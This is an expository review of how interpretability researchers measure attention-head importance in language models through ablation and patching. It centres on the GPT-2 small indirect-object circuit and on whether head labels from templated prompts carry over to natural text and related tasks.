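# Attention head importance on templated prompts and on natural text

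## What it means to say that an attention head matters

The importance of an attention head is how much a language model's predictions change, on average over some set of texts, when a researcher removes that head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the standard design for language models, that carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of the studies use, has 144 of them. To learn what a head does, researchers often measure its importance on artificial text, either sentences that a script fills in from a few templates or random words in a repeating sequence. They then name the head after the task. For example, they call a head that copies names in the templated sentences a "name mover". The evidence is mixed on whether these names still fit when the model processes ordinary writing.

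### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model of this kind takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". If each word is one token, a good model gives "Rome" a high probability as the next token. The model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits affect them. Training lowers the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Rome", a probability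 of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

Between tokens and logits the model keeps one long vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these vectors as a residual stream, a channel through which all layers communicate. The vector at a position starts as an encoding of the token there, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*,

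z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the stream after layer l, a_l is the output of that layer's attention heads, and m_l is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that works on each position separately. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Since every component enters by addition, the logits are, apart from the rescaling, a sum with one term per component.

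Only attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "in", the stream begins with no trace of the Colosseum, and some head has to bring it there. The head's QK circuit (for query and key) compares the vector at "in" with the vector at each position up to that point and turns the results into weights that add up to one. If most of the weight falls on "Colosseum", the head "attends" to that word. Its OV circuit (for output and value) is a fixed linear map that takes the vector at the attended position, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at "in". For a head at position i,

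output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j, A_ij is the weight from the QK circuit, and W_OV is the OV circuit as a matrix. The head in the example might write a vector that raises the logit of "Rome" straight away. It might equally write something like "Italy", which does nothing until a later component uses it.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads. Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero; some papers write L10H7.

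Elhage and colleagues show that an attention layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, which is why it makes sense to remove one head and leave the others in place. This is easy to get wrong in practice because software usually stores the heads' results side by side and then mixes them in a single matrix multiplication. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares erasing a head's slice before the mixing with erasing it afterward, when the slice no longer belongs to any one head. On a copying task, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap.

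### The importance score

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a component as the gap in performance between a model without it and the intact model. For a head h and a dataset D this gives

I_D(h) = E[ m(model without h, x) − m(model, x) ], for x drawn from D

where E is the average over texts x and m measures how the model does on one text. If m is the loss, a positive score means that the head helps, because predictions get worse without it, and a negative score means that it hurts. If m is a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, then higher is better and the sign turns round. Suppose that the logit of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris" by 4 in the intact model and by 1.5 without some head. The score is −2.5, and the head is a helpful one. Papers often report this as a drop of 2.5, so the sign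 convention is worth checking before comparing anything.

A head's score depends on D. A head that has no effect on D scores zero, even if it has a large effect elsewhere, and so does a head that helps on half of D and harms the other half equally. A score that is stable across samples of D also may not hold on other data. In the copying experiment of *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the ranking of all 144 heads by change in log-probability was nearly the same on one half of the data as on a held-out half (a rank correlation of 0.974), but both halves came from the same copying task.

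### What goes in the head's place

To define a model "without h", one must specify which vector replaces the head's output, since later layers still need an input there. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments. They prefer mean ablation, which uses the head's average output over a reference dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

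The information that mean ablation removes depends on the reference dataset. Averaging a head's output over many prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in" keeps what the prompts share, such as the fact that a place name should follow, but loses what distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre. Web pages share much less, so ablating the same head with an average over web pages would also remove the information that a place name should follow.

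A third method, called activation patching or resample ablation, takes the replacement from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the head's output, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The Louvre prompt detects heads that process the landmark but misses heads that identify the sentence as English, while an Italian version of the same sentence would do the reverse. Inserting the Louvre output into the Colosseum run tests whether the head is necessary for predicting "Rome", and inserting the Colosseum output into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, the necessity test can miss both.

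A head's measured importance depends a good deal on what replaces its output. Li and Janson point out that a replacement deletes the information the head carried and may also feed misleading information to later layers, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant vector that harms the model least. They tested this on the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the least harmful constant did only 11.1% of the damage done by zero ablation, 17.7% of that done by substituting the output from a randomly chosen prompt, and 33.0% of that done by mean ablation. Most of the damage recorded by the usual methods thus came from the replacement itself. Rankings were more consistent across methods than magnitudes. Mean ablation had a rank correlation of 0.825 with patching from a prompt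 with different names, and zero ablation had one of 0.590.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, go further and argue that the replacement is part of the definition of the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so we know how it works. At each position, it computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection supplies only the position in the string. Zero ablation removes this information, which the program needs. Patching from another input changes nothing, because the position information is the same for every input. The connection is therefore essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under patching, and neither result is a mistake.

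### Direct and total effect

A head's total effect is the change in the logits when a researcher replaces the head's output and lets every later component recompute. Its direct effect is the change when the researcher instead holds all later components at the values they had in the intact model, so that only the head's own term in the residual stream sum changes. A head that writes "Italy" for a later head to use can have a large total effect and hardly any direct effect.

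McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of whole layers in a seven-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, and for most prompts the direct effect was larger, even though the total effect includes knock-on damage. The reason was self-repair, in which later components partly make up for a missing one. *HydraHead* (2026) concludes that removing a single head understates its role wherever a backup exists. The meaning of "direct" also varies. *HydraHead* and Wang and colleagues freeze only the later attention heads and let the MLPs respond, so their direct effects include some that pass through other components.

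### How to measure the change

The logit difference suits prompts with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than other metrics, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of both answers equally, and partly because components' contributions to it roughly add up. It can mislead when damage to the model lowers the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's. It also requires a wrong answer for comparison, which templates supply by design but natural text does not.

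The loss can be computed for every token of any text, so it is the natural choice for web pages. But it combines all the reasons a token might be likely. For example, a head that raises the logits of all place names lowers the loss on "The Colosseum is in" without helping the model choose Rome over other places.

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the removal:

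D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) · log( P(token) / Q(token) )

with P from the intact model and Q from the altered one. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so it registers that a head does something and leaves open whether it helps or hurts.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give an example of a metric that misses a head. Head 11.10 of GPT-2 small pushes the model away from the correct name in the indirect-object task. They altered the prompts and then restored one head at a time to its original output. The effect of 11.10 showed up in logit difference and KL divergence but not in the probability of the correct name, because the altered prompts had already lowered that probability to 0.03, leaving it almost no room to fall.

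### From templates to web text

Wang and colleagues scored head 10.7, which also lowers the correct name's logit, on templated prompts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) scored it on natural text in *Copy Suppression*, using OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data.

| | On templates | On web text |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two-name sentences from fifteen templates | Passages from OpenWebText |
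| Metric | Logit difference between the two names | Loss, and KL divergence from the intact model |
| Replacement | The head's output on the same sentence with three unrelated names | The head's average output |

The importance of a head is often measured differently on templated prompts and on natural text, even within a single paper. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests heads on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. It replaces each head's output with its average over a set of such tasks and scores the answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. For educational web pages, it uses an average over natural text instead and measures loss. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but there is no way to convert a fall in F1 into an equivalent rise in loss.

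Any one of the changes can alter the result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that even within one task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the parts of GPT-2 small that matter fall into two groups depending on the template, with almost no overlap. So if a head ranks high on templates and low on web text, it may do little on web text, or the metric or the replacement may cause the difference.

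A better comparison changes only the inputs, as far as possible. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) comes closer to this with induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Its method picked out four such heads in the model OLMoE using synthetic text. On OpenWebText, removing these heads changed the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. This was measured only where the web text repeats itself, so it is good evidence that the heads continue repeated sequences in natural text, but it leaves open what they do elsewhere.

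A high score on a narrow dataset is compatible with three possibilities for what a head does on text in general. The name the head was given based on that dataset may still be accurate, as it seems to be for many induction heads. The name may describe one instance of a broader function. Or it may describe one of several unrelated functions, in which case the head is polysemantic.

In *HeadVis*, which describes Anthropic's tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report candidates for all three in Claude Haiku 3.5. Besides induction heads, they examined a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice answers. Their best guess is that it has the more general function of helping the model repeat whatever the context has marked as relevant. Another head, which earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text, also connects the two halves of a year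 such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Telling these cases apart requires looking at where the head attends and what it writes. An importance score is not enough, because ablating a head with one broad function can raise the loss on web text as much as ablating a head with three unrelated ones.

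## Indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small

In 2022 Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. They traced the behavior to 26 attention heads and named each group of heads after its role in the task. As far as they knew, this was the most detailed account yet of a natural behavior in a language model. Much of the later work on importance scores from templated prompts followed their example, and researchers were still testing new methods on the same task in late 2026.

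The task is indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John, the subject of the last clause, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once. A model can solve the task simply by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other.

### The templates

Wang and colleagues wrote fifteen templates with slots for two names, a place and an object. One begins "While [B] and [A] were commuting to the [PLACE]" and ends with B giving A an object. A script fills the name slots from a list of 100 English first names and the other slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every filler is a single token, so all sentences from one template line up token by token. Each template also has a second version with the first two names swapped, so the repeated name comes first in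 some sentences and second in others.

The fifteen templates are similar. All of them join the two names with "and" and end with "to". Six begin with "Then". In thirteen, one person gives the other something, and the remaining two describe an argument and end with "said to".

Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences and gave it an average probability of 49%. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all nine million fillings of the templates in which the repeated name comes first, and found that it consistently does badly with certain names and does not do the task at all for "Lisa".

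### Path patching

To separate a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. The method takes an original sentence and a copy in which three unrelated names fill the name slots. It also needs a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, which is the place where the researcher wants to measure the sender's influence. It then goes as follows:

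1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, holding every head at its stored output except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, with the recorded input at the receiver and everything else untouched. Let all later components recompute, and read off the logit difference.

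Step 2 keeps the change from reaching the receiver through other heads. The importance of the path is the resulting change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The team worked backward from the output. Patching the paths from heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 to the final residual stream at "to" lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attend mostly to the right name (with an average weight of 0.59) and copy it, so the team called them name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, so they are called negative name movers. This label is easy to misread. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer in which 10.7 is wrongly described as suppressing the repeated name, when on this task it suppresses the correct one.

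Next they asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the team patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads (S for subject). The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to the second "John", so the team looked for heads that supply information there and found 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first. The team found three more heads with more diffuse attention (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) by searching through the S-inhibition heads' keys, and finally found 2.2 and 4.11 by searching through the induction heads' keys.

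### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

| Class | Heads | Part in the task | Circuit's logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 0.24 |
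| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attend from a repeated name to its first mention | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Attend from a repeated name to the word after its first mention | 0.97 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Attend to the preceding word, which the induction heads need | 1.31 |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute more once the name movers are gone | no separate figure |

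The last column comes from runs of the circuit alone, with every other head's output replaced by its average. The complete circuit scored 2.62 in these runs, somewhat less than the 3.10 implied by the paper's main test. A head's direct effect is a poor guide to these numbers. The name movers have the largest positive direct effects, but removing them lowers the circuit's score much less than removing the S-inhibition heads, which mainly steer the attention of other heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports a similar result on twelve new templates. The smallest set of heads to pass its sufficiency threshold of 0.9 consisted of three of the four S-inhibition heads, while no single head scored above 0.073. The 14 heads with the largest effects in that study include nearly all of the older circuit's S-inhibition, name-mover and backup heads in layers 7 to 10, but not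 name mover 9.6.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name is the repeated one and where it first occurred. To weigh these two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The logit difference followed a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position affects the logit difference more than twice as much as identity does. Reversing the position alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

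The team identified the backup class differently from the others. When they removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and kept the eight otherwise unlabeled heads with a direct effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, 11.2 favors the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to the repeated name's second mention and writes negatively. The size of the circuit is also slightly uncertain, since the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues counts 28 heads.

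Importance scores computed on the intact model mostly fail to identify the backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well several such scores detect the eight backups. The best reached 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much each head's effect grows once the name movers are removed raised this to 0.941. They also found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

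Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these heads switch on when others fail. They gradually changed the name signal in 9.6 and 9.9 from normal through neutral to reversed, and measured the contributions of ten heads in later layers. In seven of the ten, including several backups, the contribution rose in a straight line as the signal weakened. If a head switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. They argue that these heads always oppose the name movers, and that ablation only reduces this opposition. Head 10.7 responded most strongly, with a slope seven times the next largest. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 did not measurably respond. Ten heads on one task are a small sample, but the result is a good reason to treat "backup" as a description of what happened in an ablation experiment, and not necessarily of the heads'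 function.

### What the three-name average keeps

Wang and colleagues removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". They computed a separate average for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Mean ablation removes only a head's deviation from its average, so a head whose output is the same in every filling of a template scores zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on that output.

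Much of the model's work on these sentences could be constant in this way. It has to detect that "gave a drink to" calls for a recipient, and that the recipient is probably a person already mentioned. A head that did only this would be essential to predicting "Mary" but would not appear among the 26. The logit difference would also miss it, because the head would raise the logits of both names equally. Miller and colleagues say the researcher has to choose which circuit to study. In their view, zero ablation is right if the circuit includes predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation is right if it only selects which name.

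The choice of reference dataset can also affect whether a head is important. Every two-name sentence repeats a name, so an average over these sentences preserves the fact that some name occurs twice. When the team used that average in an earlier version of the experiment, removing the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect. The same heads became important when the team changed only the reference dataset, switching to three-name sentences. No name repeats in those sentences, so their average does not contain the information that a name occurs twice.

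If a word appears in every template, researchers may not notice that it plays a part in the mechanism. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Wang and colleagues had guessed that it encodes the distance between the name's two mentions. All fifteen templates contain "and" between the names, so they could not tell from their data that the word mattered.

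The score of the whole circuit is sensitive to similar details. The 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average output. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores when they used outputs from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every position instead of only those that the circuit leaves out. The score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences; the original study used about seven per template. When they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, and kept to the circuit's positions, the median score went well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

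### Checks outside the templates

Wang and colleagues made a few checks that did not depend on the sentence templates. To test the name movers without using attention, they multiplied the model's early representation of a name by the head's OV circuit and looked at which tokens the result would favor. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%. This is solid evidence about what these heads write if they attend to a name, but it doesn't show when they do so in ordinary text or what they write when they attend to something else.

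*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) infers what a head does from its weights, without running the model on any text. It classified all three name movers as name-copying and both negative name movers as name-suppressing, in agreement with the original labels. It also found that each of these five heads implements many other relations between tokens. The weights show what a head could write, but not how many of these relations the model uses.

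To study the earlier heads, Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated the sequence once, and measured where each of the 144 heads attended.

| Average attention from a token to | Heads | Rank among all heads |
|---|---|---|
| The token just before it | 4.11, 2.2 | The two highest |
| The token after its earlier occurrence | 5.5, 6.9 | Among the five highest |
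| Its earlier occurrence | 3.0, 0.1 | Among the three highest |

Random sequences have no grammar and hardly any names, so peculiarities of the templates clearly do not explain why these six heads attend as they do. The test provides less evidence about what the heads write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV circuits copy information about position, as their account requires. Repeated random tokens are also a narrow dataset on which a head can do little besides find repeats, so a head with a second function on meaningful text would score just as well as a head without one.

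The team also checked the induction heads' output. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were both among the 20 heads, out of 144, that contributed most to the logit of the next token in the repeated sequence. This confirms that they copy, although being in the top 20 is not a demanding standard.

Less expectedly, the same measurement showed that most of the name movers, backups and negative name movers also directly affected the next token's logit, with the negative ones lowering it. So these heads act on tokens that are not names, in text with no indirect objects. They may copy whatever they attend to, which would make "name mover" too narrow a label, or they may have further functions. The measurement can't distinguish these possibilities. It covered only direct contributions, and the team did not ablate the heads to see how much the predictions depended on them. The team concluded only that the heads probably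 help to predict tokens from context beyond this task.

Natural text comes in at just one point, with head 0.10. This head attends to repeated names in the templates but did not stand out on random tokens. The team looked at its attention on passages from OpenWebText and found that it mostly attends to the current token. When that token is a name that has occurred a short while before, it attends to the earlier mention as well. This suggests that the head's response to repetition is specific to names, which the random sequences could not have revealed. But it was an inspection by eye, and the paper gives no sample size, no score and no ablation for it. Of the 26 heads, then, the study examined one on natural text, and it measured the importance of none of them there. (A further test used sentences in which both names recur, but those also came from templates.)

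### Induction heads as position signals

Induction heads normally help the model continue a repeated sequence. In the example sentence, an induction head at the second "John" follows its usual pattern and attends to "went", the word after the first "John", but "went" does not help the model find the right name.

Wang and colleagues found that the later heads instead use the induction heads' output as part of a signal for where the repeated name first appeared. They replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences in which this position signal was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. How the induction heads help produce the position signal remained unclear. When the repeated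 name comes first, the word after it is "and", which would fit the later finding by Kissane and colleagues.

From this, the paper cautions that "mainline functionality of a component does not always give a full picture." Someone who knew only that 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads would not have predicted their role in this task. Likewise, a researcher who had seen these heads only in the templates might have called them position heads and missed that they continue repeated sequences.

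GPT-2 small probably solves the task largely with parts that training shaped for other purposes. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task, with six names and 60 possible sequences. A single layer with two heads solved it perfectly. One head adds the two names together and the other adds the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancels. Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex because those models must handle many tasks. The comparison is loose, since the symbolic sequences have a fixed six-token format and GPT-2 has to find names in any kind of sentence. Still, because two heads can solve the symbolic version, the task alone does not explain why GPT-2 small involves 26 heads, most of which probably have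 other functions on ordinary text.

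## The same task in other words and in natural sentences

Wang and colleagues scored their 26 heads on fifteen similar templates. Web text differs from those templates in many ways, so researchers have mostly changed one thing at a time, such as how often each name occurs, how the sentence is built, or what the model has to pick out. Heads that matter on one template often matter on another, but the connections between heads are less stable. Few of these tests used sentences written for a purpose other than testing a model.

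### When both names are repeated

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small discards the repeated name, so it should fail on a sentence that repeats both names. Inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to" produces such a sentence, in which "Mary" is still the natural continuation but both names have occurred twice. Wang and colleagues found that on sentences of this kind the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original templates. The model does worse, as their account predicts. But if it only discarded repeated names, it would have no basis for choosing between the two, and it still favored the right one in about three-quarters of the sentences.

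In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) asked which heads the model uses on such sentences. They added a remark about Mary to each of the fifteen templates. For a harder version, they added a second remark about her, so that "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. They then measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each type, both for the full model and for the original circuit alone.

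| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeats | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Both names occur twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model gets worse as "Mary" recurs, while the circuit hardly changes, so the circuit ends up outperforming the model it should explain. This results from how researchers test the circuit. The original templates contain no second "Mary", so the original circuit's duplicate-token heads receive input only from the second "John", and the test replaces whatever they would receive from a second "Mary" with an average. The circuit therefore lacks the information that "Mary" also repeats, and suppressing "John" gives the right answer every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after their abbreviation for the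 subject's second mention. It does not happen in the full model, where S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John" in the full model, which probably helps it get most of these sentences right.

When the team repeated path patching on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads and no others. Only the connections differ: the second "Mary" adds ten to the original 110, and the third adds another ten. The added connections work against the right answer, because the duplicate-token heads now flag "Mary" as well and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers partly away from that name. With these connections, the circuit reaches a little over three-quarters of the model's logit difference.

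This is good evidence that the importance of the 26 heads does not depend on one arrangement of names. It also shows that the label "S-inhibition heads" is too narrow. A head that suppresses the subject and a head that suppresses any repeated name behave identically on the original templates, because only the subject repeats there. Nainani and colleagues call them inhibition heads instead. They also found that the model does much better if the correct name comes first in the sentence (a logit difference of 2.83, against 1.20 if it comes second). They trace this to previous-token head 2.2, which attends about twice as strongly to whichever name appeared first, though they leave the details to later work. All of these sentences still come from templates, with the extra remark in nearly the same place each time.

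The circuit can also fail on ordinary fillings of a template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) replaced the outputs of the parts of the model outside the circuit with outputs from other prompts, then looked for the inputs with the largest KL divergence between the circuit and the full model. The circuit and the full model disagreed on "a significant fraction of inputs", most strongly when the sentence contained a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace. The object isn't supposed to affect the answer in this task, so something outside the 26 heads presumably responds to it.

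Some of the failures they found come from the replacement. They also tested a circuit for completing a function's documentation with the name of its next parameter. If the replacement prompt had a parameter called "file", the circuit predicted "file", although that word was not in the original prompt. Li and Janson call this kind of error spoofing.

### From names to colors

A head that helps choose between names might also help choose between other things. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the name task with one about colors in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Each color prompt gives one worked example, then lists objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what color one of them is. GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and began by finding the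 name circuit again in the larger model.

They applied path patching to both tasks and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads on the combined list, 25 (78%) were important for both tasks. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repetition (the second "John" or the second "pencil"), and late mover heads copy a word from the context to the output. Two of them, 15.14 and 16.15, are among the most important heads for both tasks.

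In the name task, the repeated name is the wrong answer, while in the color task, the repeated object points to the right color. The name task uses three inhibition heads and a negative name mover. The color task instead uses three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15), which carry information about the object being asked about to the final position. Blocking these heads from attending to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colors. Blocking three random heads from the same layers had no effect.

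The 78% overlap is high compared with that for two other tasks. On a task about plausible end years for an event, only three of the circuit's 18 components also belonged to the name circuit. On a task about capital cities, four of 16 did. (Both counts include MLPs.) So the high overlap is probably due to the similarity between choosing a name and choosing a color. Merullo and colleagues add that there is no settled way to count overlap, since the count depends on how one decides which components belong to a circuit.

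On the color task, the inhibition heads still attended to the color words, but to all of them equally, and replacing the heads' output made the result slightly better. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and the negative mover (19.1) to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

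This intervention tests whether the heads would do their usual job if they attended to the right place. It is not a way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose the two wrong colors. Redirecting the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, a nearly automatic result because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Redirecting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. These heads work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend, as they do on the name task, and the mover heads did attend less to the wrong colors after the intervention. The inhibition heads can therefore probably suppress any competing option in the context, even if it is not a name or has not occurred twice. Based on importance scores from the color task alone, they would have ranked as useless or mildly harmful.

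### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording more systematically. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: choosing between names, recalling which item is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants kept the task but changed how the prompt was written, for instance by using three people instead of two, a passive sentence instead of an active one, or single letters instead of names. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though not every model could do every task.

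For each variant, an automated method estimated how much each connection between components mattered on 600 prompts. The circuit was the top 5% of connections. The team then scored it on 200 new prompts by its faithfulness,

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component's output taken from an altered prompt. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0. Suppose that the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −4, and the circuit under test 2. Its faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The team said that a circuit from one variant failed to transfer to another if it scored lower there than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

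| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 comparisons | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of name variants did. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Repeated sequences were the exception, as all nine pairs transferred both ways.

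The same heads can take part in a task with different connections between them, so a comparison of heads may show complete overlap where a comparison of connections shows a failure. Rai and colleagues keep or remove individual connections, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that GPT-2 small reuses all 26 heads when both names repeat. In the repeated-name study, the original connections also failed on the new sentences, giving a logit difference more than twice the model's on the hardest version.

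Most of the failures are also ambiguous, because one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two share some parts. Rai and colleagues regard only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Four of those seven involve the name task, and all three models appear among them.

In another experiment, they mixed two tasks, addition and items in boxes, in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two mechanisms are clearly different. Yet the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as each task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, and 55% only to the box circuit, but its score alone doesn't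 indicate that it is a combination. Web text mixes far more than two tasks, so a head's average importance on web text could easily combine several unrelated contributions in the same way.

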